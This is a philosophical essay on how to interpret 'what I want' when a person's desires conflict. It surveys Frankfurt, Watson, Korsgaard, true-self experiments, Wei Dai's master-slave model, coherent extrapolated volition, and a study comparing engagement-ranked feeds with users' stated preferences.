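In "Free Agency" (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is just one more desire. If we can't tell from the drinker's craving and his wish to stop which side he is on, a third desire won't help unless it has some special authority. A still higher-order desire can't supply that authority, because we could ask the same question about it, and so on without end. Frankfurt had anticipated this and replied that a person can commit himself so decisively that no further question arises.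 Watson thought this reply was arbitrary because it doesn't explain why the commitment has to be to a higher-order desire.

Frankfurt returned to the problem in 1987 and compared the commitment with checking a sum. Someone who adds a column of figures twice and gets the same total can reasonably stop, because he expects a third check to agree. This is a fair account of when to stop asking. But a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, and it is not obvious that a divided person's wants have one.

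Watson himself proposed that "what I want" names what a person values. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who, after losing, wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face. Neither sees even slight merit in the act. Watson concludes that what moves people and what they judge worth doing have partly separate sources. He also thinks that people deciding what to do usually ask which action is best, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. If he is right, there is no regress, because a judgement about what is worth doing isn't another desire that needs approval.

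However, people don't always side with their own judgements of value. A woman may think it would be better to spend the afternoon at the food bank than watching bad television, yet choose the television and not wish to be different. It would be odd to say that an alien force made her watch it. Watson conceded in 1987 that cases like this are a problem for his view. A judgement of value can also feel alien, as when someone who grew up in a strict household still believes that idleness is wicked and wishes she didn't.

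### Making one agent out of the parts

Frankfurt and Watson both look for the self among the things already in a person's mind. Christine Korsgaard thinks this is the wrong place to look. In a 1989 article on personal identity, she argues that people have to be unified because they have to act, and each has only one body to act with. Even if the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about what to do, they would have to reach some agreement before the person could act. She also argues that when people deliberate, they think of themselves as choosing between their desires rather than waiting to see which is strongest.

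Korsgaard later developed the idea through Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. She rejects the view that reason and appetite fight and the winner decides what the person does, because it leaves out the person. A city acts when its citizens follow its constitution, under which one group proposes an action, another decides on it and a third carries out the decision. The decision belongs to the whole city, including those who would have preferred something else. Likewise, when appetite proposes a lie-in and reason rejects it, the woman who gets up is the whole person, whose constitution includes both reason and appetite.

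On this view, "I want to volunteer on Saturdays" partly reports what the woman wants and partly helps make her someone who volunteers. It becomes truer as she acts on it and lets it decide how she spends a free Saturday. If she keeps saying it but stays in bed, she has not yet made an "I" that wants to volunteer.

Korsgaard argues that a person can come to exist by unifying herself, since living things make themselves all the time. An animal eats and grows to go on being the animal it is, and nobody concludes that an earlier animal must have started the process. This answers the logical puzzle of who does the unifying if nobody exists beforehand, but it doesn't show that people achieve much unity. The drinker has one body and uses it, evening after evening, to do what he has decided against. Korsgaard allows that actions can be more or less unified, and so more or less a person's own, so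 in many cases "I want" would name a self that is only partly formed.

Unity also seems too easy to achieve dishonestly. If the drinker stopped caring about his wife and children, his conflict would end and all of him would want whisky. Korsgaard argues that only someone who acts on moral principles can be fully unified, but this is one of the most disputed steps in her theory.

### A word with more than one sense

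Perhaps "what I want" has no fixed meaning, and the context determines which of a person's attitudes it refers to. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) discusses an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man who has worked all morning longs to walk in the country. Then a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and with a sinking heart he goes to visit him. Afterwards he says that he didn't want to visit at all. An onlooker could reasonably answer that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk.

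Heathwood thinks the man and the onlooker are both right because "want" has two senses, which match Fanciullo's behavioural and genuine preferences. The onlooker means what the man chose, and the man means what attracted him. The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that a woman can tell her friend, without contradicting herself, that she wants the two of them to do what the friend wants and not what she herself wants.

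The woman can switch between these senses without noticing. When her manager asks whether she wants overtime on Saturday, he needs to know what she will choose. When her friend asks the same question over dinner, he or she may mean what appeals to her. She can truthfully answer yes to the manager and no to the friend. This explanation doesn't require her mind to have parts, any more than Gosling's man needs one part for walking and another for visiting.

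The distinction also affects what is good for a person. Heathwood argues that people benefit only from getting what attracts them. If someone longs for the last slice of pizza but lets her friend have it because that seems right, she gets what she most wanted in the behavioural sense, yet she makes a small sacrifice. A theory that equated her good with her choices would imply that giving up the slice benefited her.

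Two senses of "want" aren't enough for the drinker, though. The whisky attracts him and he freely drinks it, so in both of Heathwood's senses he may want it more than he wants to stay sober. If he says "I don't want this" with the glass in his hand, we can't explain his remark just by saying that "want" can mean either attraction or choice. He seems to mean something closer to what Frankfurt or Watson had in mind.

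### Whose values the "true self" has

People seldom use a philosophical theory to decide what a friend really wants. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) describes an example the philosopher Joshua Knobe used to study how they do decide. Mark Pierpont, a Christian in the movement that encourages gay people to change, was himself attracted to men. Knobe suggests that people who value gay relationships will see Pierpont's attraction as his true self, and that those who don't will see his faith that way. The writer Noah Millman objected that, from Pierpont's own perspective, "the 'real' him is the one in conflict", because both the desire and the repression come from him.

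Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested the idea in a series of experiments. Participants read about someone whose behaviour had changed, and judged whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. For example, they were more likely to say that a father's true self had emerged if he went from neglectful to devoted than if he went from devoted to neglectful. In a further study, the changes had a political slant, and liberals and conservatives judged the person's true self in line with their own values.

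Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated these two studies with 803 Americans. The table compares effect sizes on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for once other factors have been set aside.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad change, choosing between "true self" and "surface self" | 0.39 | 0.20 |
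| Good or bad change, rating on a scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the observer's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The tendency to see good changes as more genuine was smaller the second time but still substantial. The effect of politics was far larger. Lee and Feldman had changed the rating scale for that study and let participants call themselves independent, instead of making everyone choose between liberal and conservative, which may account for some of the difference. Participants were also somewhat more likely to see the true self in changes they thought society approved of, but these correlations were weak, at 0.30 or less. Lee and Feldman cite earlier work that found the tendency to see the true self as good in several cultures.

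So when the woman's friend tells her, "Deep down, you want to volunteer", the friend may mostly be revealing that she approves of volunteering. A friend who admired hard work might be just as sure that deep down the woman wanted the overtime. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects the same belief to judgements about whether someone is happy, deserves blame or has shown weakness of will. If this is right, whether observers call the drinker weak-willed may depend partly on what they think of drinking.

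These experiments leave open whether people have a real self, but they weaken one kind of evidence about it. Frankfurt's addict and Watson's mother seem convincing partly because readers approve of the side they endorse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. He resolves to turn Jim in, then finds that he can't. By Frankfurt's or Watson's standard, Huck's sympathy seems to lie outside his real self, yet most readers feel that it is the real Huck. Philosophers have used the case against theories like theirs, but it proves less than it seems to, since readers would probably side with Huck's sympathy simply because they think it is good.

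People probably judge themselves in the same way. So we would expect the woman to regard her sympathy as the real her and her wish for admiration as a regrettable weakness, whichever did more to produce her sentence.

*Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn, 2015) rejects the true self as a standard for deciding which preferences matter. If the true self consists of a person's authentic preferences, we still need to know which preferences are authentic. If it exists before she has any preferences, nobody has explained what it is or how we could learn about it. Colburn proposes instead that a preference is inauthentic when its true explanation has to stay hidden from the person who has it.

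He uses the story of a cinema that flashed ice cream advertisements on the screen too quickly for anyone to notice. (The man who reported this later admitted to faking it.) Suppose someone in the audience learns why she wants ice cream. She may stop wanting it, or she may find other reasons for wanting it, in which case the advertisement no longer explains her desire. Or the desire may persist as a craving she now rejects. None of these outcomes leaves her with the same innocent desire and the same explanation.

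The woman could apply this test to her own want by supposing that it comes mostly from her friend's approval. If the thought puts her off volunteering, the want depended on her not knowing where it came from. If she still goes because people are hungry, she has a better claim to call the want her own. Unlike the participants in the experiments, someone who uses Colburn's test need not approve of what the person wants, since a cruel or foolish preference can pass it.

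### A hidden part and a speaking part

Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes an imaginary mind whose conscious part never learns where its goals come from. Dai devised it to test proposals for an AI that would extract people's preferences and put them in a consistent form. Anyone making such a proposal would have to say what the AI should extract from this mind.

The mind has two parts. The hidden part wants health, sex, status and power, and a fairly simple utility function could represent these wants. The conscious part controls everything the person says and does, but the hidden part influences it by giving it pleasure and pain and by rewriting its goals. The conscious part seeks pleasure, avoids pain and pursues whatever other goals it currently has, without knowing that the hidden part put them there.

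A person like this might become obsessed with number theory because mathematicians have status in her circle. She would sincerely say she loved mathematics for its own sake. One day she might decide that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that she should go into politics and philanthropy, because the hidden part had found a better route to status and power. She could honestly say she wanted power only to help people. Once her power was secure, her altruism might fade, and she would not know why.

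Readers found weak points in the model. One remarked that if the hidden part could withhold pain whenever that suited it, torture wouldn't hurt. The same reader doubted that anything seeking sex and status would choose mathematics, and thought it more likely that people generally tend to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages. Another reader replied that Isaac Newton gained a lot of status from mathematics, and someone else answered that he had no children. Wei Dai himself says the model ignores akrasia. It puts the conscious part in charge of behaviour, so it can't easily explain a woman who wants to volunteer on Saturday morning but stays in bed.

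It is still a useful test because it makes Premises 1 and 3 true by design. Suppose the hidden part has noticed that the woman's friend admires volunteers and has given the conscious part a genuine desire to feed the hungry. Wei Dai offers three ways to decide what such a person wants.

If we treat the whole mind as one agent, the hidden part's goals are the woman's real ones, and feeding the hungry is only a means to them. Wei Dai compares the conscious part to a subroutine, a piece of a program that does one job for the rest. A chess program may contain a routine that searches only for ways to attack the queen, but attacking queens is not the program's ultimate aim. On this reading, the woman has a coherent utility function and misreports it when she says "I want to volunteer."

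Unlike the routine in the chess program, the conscious part may have experiences, and perhaps only beings with experiences matter morally. It could also escape the hidden part's control. Wei Dai imagines the conscious part building an altruistic AI and switching it on before the hidden part can delete the conscious part's altruism. The woman could do something similar by signing her house over to the food bank while she still cares about hungry people.

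One reader took the hidden part to be evolution, but then its goals wouldn't be the woman's, just as spreading his genes wasn't the goal of the father with the sick daughter. Wei Dai's argument avoids this mistake only if the hidden part is something in her head that still monitors her and adjusts her goals.

Alternatively, we could count only the conscious part. The mathematician then wants what she says she wants, but Wei Dai objects that the answer would depend on when somebody asked. An AI that recorded her goals in spring might spend the autumn helping her with theorems she no longer cared about.

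A reader replied that people often want something for its own sake even though they came to want it by chance, as when they fall in love. This is a good answer to the complaint that the conscious part's goals have an arbitrary origin, but a weaker one to the complaint that they keep changing. A couple who met by chance may stay together for fifty years, whereas the hidden part will rewrite the woman's goals whenever her circumstances change.

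Finally, we could look for a compromise between the two parts. Wei Dai associates this approach with Robin Hanson, whose writing largely inspired the model, but says he isn't sure he understands the reasons for it. A compromise needs some way of weighing status against helping hungry people, and the model doesn't provide one.

### Siding with the conscious part

Alexander had argued for the conscious part on the grounds that it can reason, takes morality into account and has experiences. Hanson and others replied that this was biased against the unconscious mind and that the two sides should reach a fair compromise.

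The charge of bias is serious because, in Wei Dai's model, only the conscious part talks, so any argument about which part should count comes from one side of the dispute. Alexander later accepted something like this. He wrote that his thoughts and words were allied with the conscious side of his mind, and that he intended to respect the alliance.

But he also gave a reason for rejecting the compromise. He thinks the unconscious has only urges like the dieter's, so it can't make or keep a deal. Someone might still give in to it now and then, but to control it rather than to be fair to it, just as foresters let small fires burn so that dry wood doesn't build up and feed a large one. A dieter, for example, might allow himself a dessert on Sundays because a complete ban would end in a binge.

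The argument works against a process that merely responds to the sight of a cookie, but not against Wei Dai's hidden part, which has stable goals and adapts its methods to pursue them. Whether a compromise would be fair therefore depends on which of these the unconscious mind resembles, and there is little evidence for hidden planners with goals of their own.

When Alexander combined Wei Dai's model with the signalling theory of consciousness, the result was something close to a compromise between the conscious and hidden parts of the mind, because the hidden part has to allow some real kindness to keep the conscious part convinced of its own goodness. Alexander describes crossing the street to avoid a beggar. If the beggar had asked for money, his hidden part would have had to give some or let him doubt his own compassion. By crossing before he had thought about it, he kept both the money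 and his good opinion of himself. Once he noticed this, he thought he was unlikely to do it again.

One reader explained the street-crossing differently, saying that it makes sense to avoid an awkward encounter whatever one thinks about giving. But if Alexander is right, people can strengthen their conscious goals by paying attention to how they evade those goals. Another reader didn't recognise herself in the model at all. She said her "I" refers to her whole, undivided mind, though she is aware of only some of its activity.

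Even someone who sides with the conscious part may not want it to have sole control. A reader pointed out that people often build a moral theory, follow it to an appalling conclusion, then recoil and revise the theory. The recoil comes from unconscious processes, and people are usually glad of it. Huck Finn, for example, would have sent Jim back to slavery if he had followed his conscious principles.

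Another reader of Wei Dai thought that the conscious part should respect the hidden part's wishes only to the extent that it cares about them. The woman might decide that she doesn't mind enjoying a little admiration, as long as the food bank's clients get fed. Her generosity towards the hidden part then determines the weights, so they don't have to be chosen from outside. But the hidden part has no standing of its own, and her wish for admiration would get no weight if she despised it.

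### If the hidden part has experiences

One reason to favour the conscious part is that only it has experiences. In the discussion of Wei Dai's model, someone wondered whether the hidden part might also be conscious but unable to speak. The idea isn't absurd, since a split-brain patient's right hemisphere could pick out the shovel even though it couldn't speak.

In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules examine a general version of this possibility, the hypothesis that parts of a brain have experiences that the person who talks to us can't access. People interested in comparing the moral importance of different animals had raised the hypothesis because a human brain would probably contain more such parts than a smaller brain. Even a low probability that the hypothesis is true could then matter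 a great deal to someone who multiplies that probability by the number of parts.

The report gives reasons for doubt. Functionalists hold that a state is conscious because of how it relates to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour. A group of neurons in a brain may do something as complicated as a small animal's whole brain does, but it is very unlikely to have the right relationships to all of these. Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting on the hypothesis for now. The next report in the Rethink Priorities series gives a probability of up to 0.1 that a split-brain patient contains more than one subject of experience, and the evidence for division is much better in such patients than in an ordinary brain.

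*What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* argues that typical adults may contain subjects whose experiences matter morally but who aren't responsible for some or all of what the person deliberately does, and that ethicists should give these subjects more attention. Counting them would also be a problem, because if two conscious systems share most of their neurons, treating them as two individuals may count the same pain twice.

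Suppose the woman does contain a hidden part that suffers whenever people ignore her. That would be a reason to care about its suffering, much as we care about a neighbour's. But when she says "I want to volunteer", "I" still wouldn't refer to the hidden part, just as it doesn't refer to her neighbour.

### What she would want if she knew more

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should be guided by what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act only where the answers agreed, and would do less the more uncertain or contradictory they were. Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of conflicts between people, but the proposal also implies a way to handle conflicting wants within one person.

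If the woman knew everything relevant, she would know how much of her want came from a wish for approval and what her Saturdays at the food bank achieved. The AI would predict how learning this would change her wants. If she would still want to volunteer no matter which of her parts led the reflection, the AI could count that as her wish. If the answer depended on which part led, the AI would not act on it. "What I want" would then refer to whatever her parts would agree on after reflection, and on many questions they might not agree on anything.

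The condition about being more like the person she wishes she were is harder to apply, because her parts may disagree about who that person is. Frankfurt's critics would ask why a wish about herself should have special authority. A reader of Wei Dai's essay objected that extrapolation works only if we can correct a person's beliefs without changing her desires. Some people have built their whole identity on a delusion, and correcting it might leave little of them.

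Philosophers have disagreed about whether even the first condition, knowing more, is justified. David Enoch objects that putting fresh batteries in a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for it to show. If a person's desires make things good for her, there is no independent fact for better-informed desires to get right, so there seems to be no reason to prefer them to her current ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the information lets her respond to the option as it really is. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but love it once she tries it. Before she tries it, she is responding to her idea of pineapple rather than to the fruit.

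This is a good reason to tell the woman what a shift at the food bank is like, but not to replace her desires with those of the person she wishes she were, because that changes how she responds rather than what she is responding to. It also doesn't settle what to do for her before she learns the facts. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes someone who wants to smoke only because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help him get cigarettes.

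### Clicks and stated wants

Software designers already have to choose between different signs of what people want. Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicting whether a user will click on, reply to or linger over them, and so treat this behaviour as a revealed preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the resulting rankings with what users said they wanted to see.

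In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that the site's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, among other things, whether the user wanted to see posts like each one. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm picks their posts. Yet users in the study rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary) higher than the most recent posts. They rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those political posts were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

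The users' answers may not represent the real person any better than their clicks do, even if the clicks came from an impulsive part of the mind. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked the same twenty or so posts by users' answers. It contained less anger, more happiness and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and there were fewer posts from people on that side. When asked what they wanted, these users favored posts that made the feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

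There are several reasons not to rely too much on this result. The simulated feed could draw on only about twenty posts, half of them picked by the algorithm, so few polite posts from the other side may have been available. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they may have tired of answering questions. Some may also have given the answers they thought a sensible person would give.

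Clicks have a similar limitation, since people can click only on what they are shown. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* gives an extreme example from the writer Tom Slee. A man who has fallen down a well agrees to pay his friend a million dollars for a rope. His choice reveals that he prefers paying to dying, but he would rather have the rope for free.

Milli and colleagues also tested a version of the feed that, when a user had rated two posts equally, put the one without hostility to the other side first. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own camp. The users had not asked for this rule; the researchers chose it because they thought less hostility would be better.
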